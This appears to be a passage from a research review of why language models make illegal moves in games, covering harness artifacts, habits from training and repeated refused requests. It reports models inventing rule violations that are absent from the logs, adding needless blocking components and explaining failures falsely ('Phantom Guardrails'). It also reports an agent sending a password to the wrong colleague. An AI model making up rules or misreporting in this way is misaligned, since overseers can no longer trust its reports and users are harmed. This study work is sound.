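| Model | Noticed the conditions, without | Noticed the conditions, with | Correct if noticed, without | Correct if noticed, with |
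|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 96.3% | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2% | 97.4% | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 80.0% | 97.3% | 66.2% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% | 94.1% | 70.1% | 69.4% |

With reasoning, the Qwen models noticed the conditions more often but obeyed them much less often. This is close to what the habit view describes, since failing to notice the conditions can't explain the drop. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well with or without reasoning. The 80 puzzles are also variations on only ten basic ones, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

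Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered competition problems from 33.3% to 53.7%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75.4% to 31.1%. Long reasoning gave the model more chances to return to a familiar solution, but the model also needed it for hard problems. The best of three hints telling the model to trust the question raised its score on the altered problems only to 45.3%.

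The contrast with atomic chess may come from the newer models or from the task. Working out what a capture destroys takes calculation, so extra reasoning can help. The altered puzzles are easy if the model accepts the stated conditions, and more reasoning mainly creates more chances to doubt those conditions. Choosing from a list of legal moves also takes little calculation, but in Liu and colleagues' chess results, most reasoning models rarely made illegal requests when given a list.

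### Right calculations and wrong choices

The knowing-doing gap is the name for cases where a model states the right action or rule in its reasoning and then does something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it with the model Gemma 2 27B. In each of 64 games, the model chose 50 times among colored buttons with unknown average rewards. The prompt told it to write down and follow the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives each button a score:

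score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term favors buttons the player has rarely tried. An untried button has n = 0 and an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button before it repeats one.

The researchers counted the model's reasoning as correct if its calculations gave the highest score to the right button, which happened 87% of the time. (The figure in the appendix is 89%.) Even when its reasoning was correct, the model often made the "greedy" choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. In the main text, the figures are 58% for greedy choices and 21% for the right button.

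It is unclear what the 58% and 21% are shares of. The paper presents them as shares of the cases with correct reasoning, but it also describes the 87% as the sum of a row in its results. If the two figures belong to that row, they are shares of all choices, and 67% of choices in the cases with correct reasoning would be greedy and 24% right. The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy share. On any of these readings, the model followed its own correct calculation less than a quarter of the time.

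None of these errors was an illegal request, because the model could press any button. The example that the researchers print also looks more like a mistake in reasoning than a habit overriding a decision. The model correctly gives the untried buttons infinite scores. It gives green a score of about 1.47, but then writes that green has the highest score and presses it. The action matches the model's stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicts its calculation.

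Another of their experiments suggests that the problem was specific to untried buttons. When a fixed routine tried every button at the start, Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as the UCB algorithm.

Schmied and colleagues found something closer to a habit from training in a smaller model. They repeated one action many times in the history of the game and checked whether the model would copy it. After many repetitions, Gemma 2 2B chose the most frequent action about 96% of the time, even though a better one was available. Gemma 2 27B did so about 14% of the time. The researchers suspect that this tendency comes from learning to imitate text, which would mean that the habit had mostly disappeared in the larger model.

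*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the UCB test with three options and the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model identified the best option in only 13.7% of steps and chose it in 41.6% of those steps. Random choice would have picked it a third of the time. This model's main difficulty was identifying the best option.

*STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests models on managing a store's inventory, argues that earlier evidence for the knowing-doing gap does not properly separate failures to understand a situation from failures to act on that understanding. The same concern applies to rules. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) found that a model playing an unfamiliar puzzle game could state plausible rules without understanding them accurately enough to guide its play. So a model that repeats a rule correctly may not know what it implies for the current move.

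### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

In unpropagated refutation, the model writes down why a move is wrong and then plays it, which looks like direct evidence of habit. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti use such reasoning traces to attribute failures to particular causes. This method works only if the text reflects how the model chose its move.

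A model's written reasoning does affect its choices. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this in simple grid worlds by moving the beginning of a model's reasoning from one decision to another and then forcing the model to act. The model's actions followed the transplanted reasoning. The paper concludes that some failures come from how a model turns information into action, not from missing information, but adds that its measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

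An explanation can also sound convincing while containing little of the reason for a choice. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) asked models to explain their moves in 200 endgame puzzles. She then removed the names of the moves from GPT-4.1-mini's explanations and asked other models to identify the move each one defended. In a test on 50 of the puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B identified the move 4.7% of the time from the position alone and 7.3% with the masked explanation. With the move names left in, it succeeded 68.0% of the time, so most of the useful information was in the names.

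Irrelevant explanations still changed the models' preferences. Given only the position, Qwen2.5-32B ranked the correct move among its top three in 42% of the puzzles. This fell to 26% when Parfenova added a short explanation from a different puzzle. Plausible but unrelated chess writing can draw a model away from the right move, much as the habit view suggests.

A trace in which the model rejects a move and then plays it shows that the relevant information was available, but not that habit outweighed it. The model might have lost the conclusion in a long analysis or confused two similar moves. In atomic chess, it might also have rated every alternative as worse. That last explanation can't apply to an illegal move when legal ones are available, so a trace in which the model rejects a move because it isn't on the list and then plays it would be stronger evidence for habit.

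### Whether illegal requests resemble usual moves

If habits cause illegal requests, the requested moves should be ones that people often play in similar positions. No published study appears to have tested this for language models that were given a list of the legal moves.

The closest evidence comes from small networks trained only on chess. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a network on complete games but never trained it to predict the reply to a check. In 8,313 new positions where the player to move was in check, the network put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal without the check. A network with the full training put 2% on such moves. Most of the first network's errors were ordinary chess moves in the wrong situation, not random codes.

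The network ranked the legal replies almost normally. When there were at least two, the one it gave the highest probability was the move played in the actual game 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained network and 30% by chance. Yet it still gave about half its total probability to moves that ignored the check. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training, a third of the probability shifted away from those moves after less than 1% of the data that a new network would need.

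This shows what a habitual error looks like, but the network had never learned to answer a check and received neither a written rule nor a list of legal moves, so nothing counteracted the habit. A language model that has learned the rule might behave differently.

The view also seems to predict fewer requests for illegal moves in newly invented games, where the model has no habits to overcome. This prediction is clear only when the prompt lists the legal moves, because without a list, familiarity also helps a model find them, as the high rates of illegal moves in unfamiliar chess positions show. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that some chess networks seem reliable mainly because they have a strong bias toward familiar kinds of games.

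The strategy game that Lucca wrote in November 2026 can't have appeared in the training of the models he tested, yet nearly all of their free-text decisions were invalid, often because they broke a rule stated in the prompt. Habits from that game can't explain the errors, but habits from other strategy games might, since the new game borrows from an established genre. The result doesn't test the prediction, however, because the models were small and wrote these answers without a numbered list of the legal actions.

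Another approach is to disguise a familiar game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), researchers changed the symbols in tic-tac-toe and left out its name, but models often recognized the game from its rules and could still have used remembered strategies. They recognized it much less often in less obvious versions, including one told as a story. Performance stayed mostly the same across the disguises, which suggests that memories of the familiar version were not the main cause of the errors.

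Świechowski and colleagues' tests with renamed games give this view more support. All four models predicted fewer game states exactly when the names in the rules were replaced with unrelated dictionary words than when they were replaced with random strings. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted 31.3% exactly with dictionary words and 41.1% with random strings. Dictionary words, unlike random strings, have associations that may conflict with the rules. In Farmers, the models added a common-sense restriction to the rules, although Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out when asked that the written rules didn't include it. However, the models made these errors while simulating games, not while choosing from a list.

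A direct test could use ordinary chess positions and ban one otherwise legal move in each. The banned move would be one that people often play there, such as castling, in half of the trials and a rare move in the other half. The prompt would state the ban and leave the move off the list, and the model would have to name the banned move before choosing, so that it could not request the move merely because it had overlooked the ban. If habits outweigh stated options, models should request the banned common moves much more often than the rare ones, and most often in positions where they strongly favor the same move when it is allowed.

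## The view that the test setup produces many of the errors

The number of illegal requests a test records depends partly on how the researchers asked for the move and how their harness scored the reply, whereas the explanations so far all place the fault in the model. The harness can record an error where the model made none, and a poor prompt can cause real errors that a better one would avoid. On this view, many published rates of illegal moves reflect the test setup as much as the model.

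A good deal of evidence supports this view. Unreadable replies outnumbered illegal moves in *LLM CHESS*, and Kolasani and colleagues also found that models played better when the prompt included the board and the list of legal moves than when the models had to request them with commands.

### Replies that the harness cannot read

Parsing failures are common outside games too. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often a fixed search pattern failed to find an answer in models' replies to multiple-choice questions. On one science test, the pattern failed on 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model and on none from the next size up. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the failure rate was 5.2% on an easy test and 47.4% on a hard one. If a game harness counted such replies as illegal moves, some models would seem almost unable to follow the rules and others would seem to follow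 them perfectly.

Recent chess results may contain errors of this sort. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave models 559 puzzles, each with the position in FEN and a list of the legal moves. The models could answer in UCI or SAN, but had to wrap the move in JSON, a structured text format. They had to give one move per position, so the illegal-move rates below appear to be per request.

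| Model | Illegal rate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 9.0% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 4.9% | 26.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.6% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.2% | 55.4% |

Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Luna solved almost the same share of puzzles, but Muse Spark's illegal rate was 18 times as high, so chess ability can't explain the gap. Lesort and colleagues suggest that bad formatting can be a cause and that better formatting instructions might help some models. They don't report how many errors were malformed replies, so the suggestion remains untested.

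The same uncertainty affects *MINDGAMES*, which covers 944 agents entered in a 2025 competition. According to the main text, agents in the competition's final stage made invalid moves in the party game Secret Mafia because they had an outdated picture of the game. But the appendix classifies 79.7% of the failures in that game as replies that the engine could not parse. An outdated picture could lead an agent to name a player who is already out, but it would not normally make the reply unreadable.

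A parsing error may be the model's fault, since following the requested format is part of the task, but it isn't evidence that the model chose an illegal move.

### Replies that run out of tokens

A reasoning model's output token limit covers both its reasoning and its answer. If the model reaches the limit before it answers, the harness may receive an empty reply.

Ruoss and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world, where the model moves a player to a target by answering "up", "down", "left" or "right". They varied the limit from 32 to 32,768 tokens and ran 100 episodes at each setting, with one expert example in the prompt. A limit of 32 tokens was enough for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the two Gemini 1.5 models, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o needed 64 when the grid was an image. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview needed between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Below that,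 they returned no usable action, so their scores fell and their rates of illegal actions rose, both sharply.

The researchers normally allowed 2,048 tokens, which was enough for the other models, but they raised the limit to 8,192 for the o1 family. With a limit of 2,048, the o1 models would have appeared unable to choose among four directions.

Even the higher limit may have been too low in some conditions. With one expert example and the positions given as coordinates, o1-preview reached the target in 99–100% of episodes. With two or more examples, almost 100% of its actions were illegal. A second example is unlikely to have made the model unable to name one of the four directions. The longer prompt may have led to longer reasoning that reached the limit, but this is a guess, because Ruoss and colleagues tested the limit only with one example.

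### Notation and missing history

A model may know a good move but have trouble writing it in the notation the test harness requires. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) reports fewer illegal moves with standard algebraic notation (SAN), which PGN records use, than with UCI notation, though it gives no figures. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that models trained on chess puzzles learned reasonably well with SAN and much worse with UCI. Both papers suggest that SAN is more common in the chess writing that models learn from.

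On the randomly arranged boards of Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed less often in UCI than in SAN. SAN can require an extra detail when two pieces of the same type can reach the same square. If knights on b1 and f3 can both go to d2, a player moving the b1 knight has to write `Nbd2`, because `Nd2` is ambiguous. A strict parser would reject `Nd2` even though either knight could legally make the move. Accepting both notations, as Liu and colleagues do, reduces the problem.

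The way a prompt shows the board could also matter. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes how tokenizers merge some neighboring characters in a FEN string, so that rows that look equal become different numbers of tokens. The researchers used a text drawing of the board instead, but discovered late in training that it had a similar flaw at the ends of rows. However, an untrained Qwen2.5 model had performed about equally well with all the formats they compared, so this is weak evidence that tokenization causes many errors.

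Switching from text to images had a much larger effect in the tests by Ruoss and colleagues. In tic-tac-toe, the Gemini 1.5 models made mostly legal moves when they received the board as text, but up to about 60% of their moves were illegal when they received it as an image. The models could evidently apply the rule against playing on an occupied square, but had trouble identifying which squares were occupied in the image.

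Some prompts leave out information the model needs, such as the earlier moves that determine castling rights. Earlier actions can also show the model what format to use. *LMAct* replaced illegal actions with random legal ones and kept the replacements in the history. Models controlling a simulated cheetah could therefore see the required format, a list of six numbers, even without expert examples in the prompt.

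### ChatGPT's chess in 2023

In an informal demonstration from 2023, a chess player showed how much the prompt could matter for early chatbots. The player gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, the complete record of the game in standard notation on every turn. With this prompt, ChatGPT usually played legally for 20 to 30 moves. It checkmated the player on move 19 after a deliberately strange opening, and beat Stockfish's weakest level in 22 moves. When the player prompted it conversationally instead, ChatGPT could no longer find a legal move by move 8 in one game and move 14 in another.

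The opening was strange, so the model was probably not repeating a memorized game. It could work out legal moves from the record, but it didn't show that ability in the ordinary conversation. A high rate of illegal moves under a single prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know the rules.

Still, the demonstration included only six games with GPT-3.5, and the two prompts differed in several ways. The special prompt also delayed errors but didn't prevent them. On move 20 of one game, ChatGPT tried to move a rook through its own pawn, and on move 33 of another, it tried to capture its own queen. Starting a fresh conversation with the same record didn't help, so a full context window was not the cause. GPT-4 played legally for a long time even without the special prompt.

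*OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes 2024 experiments by the blogger Dynomight in which GPT-4o played much better when the prompt included three examples of positions and answers, and when the model had to repeat all the earlier moves before giving its own. With both changes, it did almost as well as an older OpenAI model that continued a text instead of holding a conversation. Dynomight theorized that the chat format itself hurts play. The experiments measured how well the model played, and legality was only part of that.

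### What the harness does after an error

Each of the four games in *MINDGAMES* handles invalid actions in its own way.

| Game | Task | Consequence of an invalid action | Games with an error, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate with or betray two opponents | The harness substitutes "cooperate" | 0.0% |
| Colonel Blotto | Divide troops among three battlefields | One retry, then loss of the game | 8.5% |
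| Codenames | Give a one-word clue to a teammate | An illegal clue ends the game | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Find or hide the secret killers | In votes, one retry, then elimination; the harness silently corrects some other actions | 50.3% |

The harness repaired every invalid action, so the 0.0% in the first row doesn't show that every agent followed the rules. The games also differ in difficulty, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from the error policy.

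An agent with the same error rate can forfeit far more or fewer games depending on how the harness handles invalid actions. Suppose an agent takes seven turns, about the average in the final stage, and each request has an independent 5% chance of being invalid. If the first invalid action ends the game, the agent forfeits 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30% of its games. If the agent gets one retry per turn, it forfeits only when both requests fail, which happens on 0.05² = 0.25% of turns and in about 1.7% of games. If the harness substitutes a default action, the agent never forfeits.

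The policy can also distort the ranking of players. In Secret Mafia, the top agent among those using small models made errors in 4 of its 130 games. Its opponents made errors in 129 of them, and 61 games ended when an opponent forfeited, so the agent's rank partly reflects how often other agents failed. The organizers suggest treating a ranking as a measure of how well agents survive their opponents' errors when more than about 30% of games contain an error and the games that end early typically stop before half their expected length.

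### Missing and invented rules

The harness can contain mistakes in the game's rules. In the game Farmers, models assumed that buying one commodity replaces another. Świechowski and colleagues think the people who wrote the rules left this out by accident. The models' answers matched what the game's designers probably intended, but counted as errors because the program followed the rules as written.

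Developers increasingly use language models to find and repair problems in a harness, which creates a new source of mistakes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, tested whether models would report violations that had not happened. They gave five models logs from a simple board game in which every move was labeled legal. Each model could add from zero to four components to the harness, including one that blocks a "special-rule violation". No such violation could occur in these games, so the right response was to leave that component out.

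When the logs had no noticeable pattern, the models added it in 0 of 60 runs. When a few games happened to repeat a square, the models added it in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that were not in the logs. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15. In some explanations, the models claimed that returning to the same position probably broke a rule. This claim resembles a real chess rule about repetition.

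The error required three conditions:

- The pattern had to resemble a familiar rule. Three other patterns, such as moves in the same column, produced no invented violations in 180 runs.
- The prompt had to leave open whether there were other rules. One sentence saying that the rules were complete reduced the count to 0 of 60.
- The instructions had to imply that something had gone wrong. Replacing "failing games" with neutral wording also reduced it to 0 of 60.

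The third condition no longer applied when the models improved a harness over several rounds. With neutral instructions and a rule that accepted any change that didn't lower the score, 1 of 60 harnesses contained the unnecessary component after the first round, and 11 did after the fourth. When the model had to cite a real failure that the component would prevent, none of the 60 harnesses contained it.

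These invented rules did not raise any rate of illegal requests, because the added component blocked no legal moves. But the experiment shows that a model's explanation of an agent's failure can be false even when the log contradicts it. Researchers who use a model to sort illegal requests by cause should check its labels against the game engine and not tell it in advance that the log contains errors.

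### Errors that remain with a better setup

If the setup caused all illegal requests, they should disappear when the parser accepts any clear answer, the model has enough tokens and the prompt lists the legal moves. Few experiments clearly meet all three conditions, but several come close:

- In Ananda Kumar's card game, where every reply was readable, Gemma-4-31B still made 21 illegal requests.
- In the chess tournament of Liu and colleagues, the median illegal rate with a list, not counting unreadable replies, was still 1.6% per request.
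- In *LLM CHESS*, some models asked for the legal moves and then requested a different one.
- Ruoss and colleagues gave the Gemini 1.5 models a list in all their main chess tests and far more tokens than they seemed to need, but these models still often made illegal moves. Their parser was strict, so some of these may have been formatting errors.

The test setup also doesn't easily explain why errors depend on the position. Pleiss and colleagues used the same prompt and parser throughout, yet failure rates rose steeply on unfamiliar boards, even when Claude's cut-off replies were excluded. The prompts didn't list the legal moves, so better parsing and a higher token limit would still leave many errors that a list might prevent.

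All 339 errors recorded in the final stage of Codenames were readable clues that broke the rules, typically by giving away a hidden word. The prompt stated that a clue may not contain any word on the board, so the harness did not cause these errors, although it made their consequences serious.

The test setup therefore explains many recorded errors, and in some studies probably most of them. It does not explain errors where the list of legal moves is correct and the model makes a readable request for a move that isn't on it. Other explanations need to account for these requests, which are rare.

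### What a study needs to report

Two illegal rates are comparable only if readers can tell how each study produced them. A study should report the following details:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, test date and reasoning setting | The same model can have very different rates with and without reasoning |
| A complete example prompt, showing the rules, board, history and any legal list | Missing information can make legal play impossible or much harder |
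| The notation requested and every format the parser accepts | A strict parser can reject legal moves |
| Separate counts of illegal requests, unreadable replies, empty replies and timeouts | Only illegal requests show that the model chose a forbidden action |
| The token limit and the share of replies that reached it | A low limit affects reasoning models most |
| The number of retries, the error message and the final consequence | These determine how many errors a model can make and what they cost |
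| Raw counts per request, per turn and per game | A low rate per request can mean an error in most games |
| How often a random answer in the right format would be legal | A low illegal rate means little if almost any answer is legal |
| In games with opponents, forfeits by each side | A player can rise in the ranking because others fail |

Publishing the raw replies would let other researchers run a different parser on them and see how much the illegal rate changes.

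## Why models repeat a request that has been refused

When a harness refuses an illegal request and prompts the model again, the model's next reply is evidence about what went wrong the first time. A single illegal request often fits all four explanations, but they differ more in what they predict the model will do after a refusal.

| Explanation | Likely next reply | What should help |
|---|---|---|
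| The model has lost track of the game | A different illegal move that would be legal on the same wrong board | A correct board |
| The model missed the instruction to use the list | A legal move, because the refusal works as a reminder | A reminder |
| A habit from training outweighs the list | The same move again | Blocking the move |
| The harness cannot read the reply | Another reply in the same unreadable form | A different format |

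A refusal adds the refused move to the prompt, and language models tend to copy recent text in the prompt. A model may therefore repeat a move that it had no particular tendency to choose before, which makes an exact repeat weaker evidence for the habit view than it seems.

Most research on repeats comes from web browsing, text adventures and reasoning puzzles, so it is indirect evidence about board games in which the prompt lists every legal move.

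### Agents already stuck in a loop

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when a conversation already contains several failures. They ran agents, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, on the simulated websites of WebArena and searched the logs for repeated actions. They checked by hand that the agent had kept issuing an invalid action and that the website was working. They then gave 13 models the conversation up to the point where the agent had issued the action three times or, in other cases, six times, and asked for the next action.

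In one example, an agent searching a customer's order history keeps clicking button 1492, which doesn't exist. WebArena describes the page in text and gives each element an identifier, so the agent could have checked whether the button was there, even though the legal actions aren't explicitly listed.

Another model, o4-mini, graded the replies. A reply got the lowest score if it repeated the action, a middle score if it changed the action without mentioning the repetition, and the top score if it changed the action and mentioned the repetition. The table shows how often some of the models repeated the action again.

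| Model | Repeated the action again |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% |

The figure for DeepSeek-reasoner leaves out some cases that were too long for the model. Size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family, where the 7-billion-parameter model repeated the action only slightly more often than one ten times as large.

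These rates don't show how often models get stuck in ordinary use, because every case came from a run in which some agent had already failed several times. Most of the models were also continuing a loop that another model had started. The grading is also imperfect, since o4-mini agreed with human graders about 76% of the time on a sample of 160 replies from all parts of the benchmark. Spotting an identical action is probably easier than most of the judgments it had to make, though.

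In the order-history example, the agent writes that it needs page 2, then page 1, then page 2 again, but it clicks the same button each time. One button is unlikely to lead to both pages, so the clicks are hard to explain as a consistent plan based on a wrong picture of the page. The agent may have been copying its earlier click and writing a new reason for it.

### Repeats in text adventures

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured repeats over whole games. The benchmark contains 122 text adventures, in which the player types short commands such as "get lamp" and the game answers in prose. Its current version includes models from late 2026. The standard prompt doesn't list the legal commands, but it suggests typing "help", which in most of the games shows the types of command available. Each model gets 100 steps per game in the main test.

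A program counts a failure when the model keeps sending exactly the same command after explicit negative feedback, or when its commands repeat in a word-for-word loop. It does not count reworded commands, since rewording can be a sensible way to find out which wording the game accepts. The published totals combine these repeats with errors in which a command refers to an object that isn't there.

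| Model | Benchmark score | Failures per game, both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.2 | 4.4 |
| o3, medium reasoning | 58.7 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 32.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 35.1 | 132.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.9 | 67.5 |

Gemma's total exceeds the number of steps, so a single step can apparently count as more than one failure. The last two models almost never made an illegal request in Ananda Kumar's card game, where the prompt listed the legal moves and the harness never prompted the model again after an error. The games and counting methods are very different, so the list cannot fully explain the difference in results. Still, the same model can make almost no errors in one setup and fail constantly in another.

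Cui and colleagues also examined the hardest part of the benchmark, 54 adventures written for human players. The strongest models without extended reasoning got parser errors on 9.7% of their commands, compared with 6.9% for the strongest reasoning models at the time. Cycles of repeated actions were almost as common with reasoning, appearing in 51.2% of games, as without it, at 52.4%. Some of those cycles may have consisted of legal commands that achieved nothing.

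The newest models still fail in these ways. In their first 100 steps of the same adventures, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 failures of the two kinds per game and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 8.2. Cui and colleagues report that earlier models often began a walkthrough they remembered from training and fell into a loop after an unexpected event, whereas GPT-6 Astra returned to the walkthrough and finished it. Those loops are consistent with the habit view, but also with the view that the model had lost track, because the remembered commands no longer suited the game's state.

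One problem in the same benchmark fits the test-setup view. Several Claude models released after Opus 4.6 often wrote a command and then invented the game's reply and their own next commands, and the harness passed all of this text to the game. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.8, 478 of 1,100 replies had this form, and the model's average best score on comparable runs fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. The researchers fixed the problem by having these models submit each command through a separate tool. The tool gave the models no new information about the games, so the failures had come from the format of the exchange.

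### How a failed attempt makes a repeat more likely

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures copying most directly. It studies small models that call software tools, and compares what a model writes before and after a failed call and its error message appear in the conversation. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. They never wrote the failing call before it appeared in the conversation, but afterwards they reproduced it token for token in 19% of cases.

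A habit from training can't explain these repeats by itself, because the call was never the model's first choice before the failure. Seeing the call fail made the model more likely to write it.

A failure adds two things to the conversation: the text of the failed call and the information that it failed. To separate them, the study also uses a neutral reply, which acknowledges the call without indicating whether it worked. Let C be the conversation before the call, a the call, and P the probability that the model writes a next. The total change in log P(a) is the sum of two parts:

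- **Effect of the text:** log P(a | C, a, neutral reply) − log P(a | C)
- **Effect of the error message:** log P(a | C, a, error message) − log P(a | C, a, neutral reply)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a call has a probability of 1%, seeing the call's text multiplies that probability by 40, and the error message then halves it. The model understands the message in the sense that the message makes a repeat less likely, but the probability still rises from 1% to 20%. An error message prevents repeats only if it lowers the probability more than the text raises it.

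Repeating a refused request differs from the copying that Schmied and colleagues found in small Gemma models, which favored whichever action was most frequent in the history. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) points out that the Gemma test did not depend on whether the action had failed. The paper extends the newer measurement to models that play games.

Earlier mistakes can also cause new, different mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into the record of a long task and found that the more errors the record contained, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. The length of the conversation can't explain this, because accuracy was always compared at the same turn. Among models that did not reason before answering, larger ones were no less affected.

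Knowing the right answer only partly protects a model from being misled by wrong answers earlier in the conversation. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models attempted each problem 50 times, with and without such errors. If strong knowledge protected a model, its success rates with and without the errors should be correlated across problems. On spatial reasoning problems with two earlier errors, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, too low to distinguish from no relationship. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, tested on science questions, the correlation fell from 0.38 after two errors to 0.06 after ten.

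A model may stay close to a wrong answer even after recognizing that it is wrong. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. When a model had correctly declared the draft wrong, its new answers still tended to resemble the draft in structure. In these cases, GPT-OSS-20B performed much worse than without a draft, while Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without one.

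These results suggest a drawback to the common practice of naming the illegal move in the error message, as the harness of Kolasani and colleagues does. This tells the model exactly what to avoid, but it also puts another copy of the move in the conversation. A simple experiment could compare this message with one that says only "that move is not on the list."

### Feedback that doesn't say what went wrong

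Some games give the model little help in correcting an error. ALFWorld, the simulated household in *TALES*, responds to every failed command with "Nothing happens", so the player can't tell whether the game didn't recognize the words or the action is impossible. In the adventure game Zork, Claude 3.5 Haiku typed "pray" for 36 steps. The game responded, "If you pray enough, your prayers may be answered", which could easily encourage a player to continue.

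Weaker models did badly in ALFWorld. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 0% there but 56.5% in the benchmark's cooking games, which explain errors. ALFWorld also has a stricter parser and gives no credit for partly completed tasks, so its vague error message may not be the main cause. Eight of the ten best models completed every ALFWorld task, so strong models can manage without an explanation.

A list of legal actions can make up for an uninformative message. When Xu and colleagues compared lists with templates, repetitive actions, like invalid ones, were less common with lists in ALFWorld. For most models, this was not true in the science laboratory, where the lists were much longer. The study counted any redundant step that failed to advance the task as repetitive, not only repeated illegal requests.

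A failed action may also leave the model looking at the same situation. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) had a language model solve a mechanical puzzle called a Lockbox, in which trying to move a locked joint changes nothing. The agent often repeated near-identical sequences of actions, and trials with more of these loops tended to have lower success (correlation −0.69). Loops were less common when observations were noisier, possibly because the noise made successive prompts differ. However, this evidence is a correlation, and noise could affect the agent in other ways.

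In board games also, a refusal leaves the position and the list of legal moves unchanged. The only additions to the model's input are the refused request and the error message.

A model may also fail to notice that its action had no effect. In one *MIRAGE-Bench* case, an agent had to send private messages to two colleagues, Mike and then Mark. Its click to open Mark's conversation was malformed, so the page still showed Mike's. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. In the benchmark's tests where an action did not have the expected result, models acted on a false picture of the page in 20.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 56.4% (two Llama models) of cases.

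This is good evidence that losing track can result from a failed action as well as cause one. In chess, a model that lost track in this way would next request a move that would be legal only if the refused move had gone through. Researchers could look for this pattern if they saved the full sequence of requests.

### Deleting or blocking the failed attempt

If a failed attempt encourages copying, one remedy is to delete it and ask again. *Feedback That Backfires* credits this advice to Yang (2026), who found that retries failed more often when the failed attempt was still in the conversation.

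Deleting the attempt can also make things worse. If the model's first choice was illegal, deletion restores the prompt that produced it, and a model that always gives its most likely answer (greedy decoding) will repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* reports that this clean retry was the worst method in the earlier study under greedy decoding. A model that samples its answers at random may choose differently, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

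*Feedback That Backfires* concludes that the conversation after a failure must differ from the one before it by something other than the failed action. A harness could, for example, remove the refused move and add a sentence asking the model to choose from the list of legal moves. The paper also proposes preventing the model from writing any string that has already failed. This is narrower than action masking, because the model can still make any other illegal request.

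Such a ban would help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a chess model requests an illegal move, and the harness blocks only that move. If the next request is legal, the problem was probably a strong tendency to produce that particular move. If the next request is a different illegal move that would be legal in the same mistaken position, the model has lost track of the game. If the model chooses correctly after a reminder, with nothing blocked, it probably overlooked the list of legal moves.

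### Why dependent errors defeat retries

Retries work well if errors are independent. If a harness allows three attempts per turn and 1% of requests are illegal, the chance that all three are illegal is 0.01³, or one in a million. Over a game of 40 turns, the chance of a forfeit is about 0.004%.

If the first request on a turn is still illegal 1% of the time but each retry is illegal half the time, the chance of forfeiting the turn becomes 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%. Over 40 turns, the chance of forfeiting at least one is 1 − 0.9975⁴⁰ ≈ 9.5%. The table gives the result for other retry error rates.

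| Chance that a retry is illegal | Forfeit per turn | Forfeit within 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.0001% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 0.64% | 23% |
| 100% | 1% | 33% |

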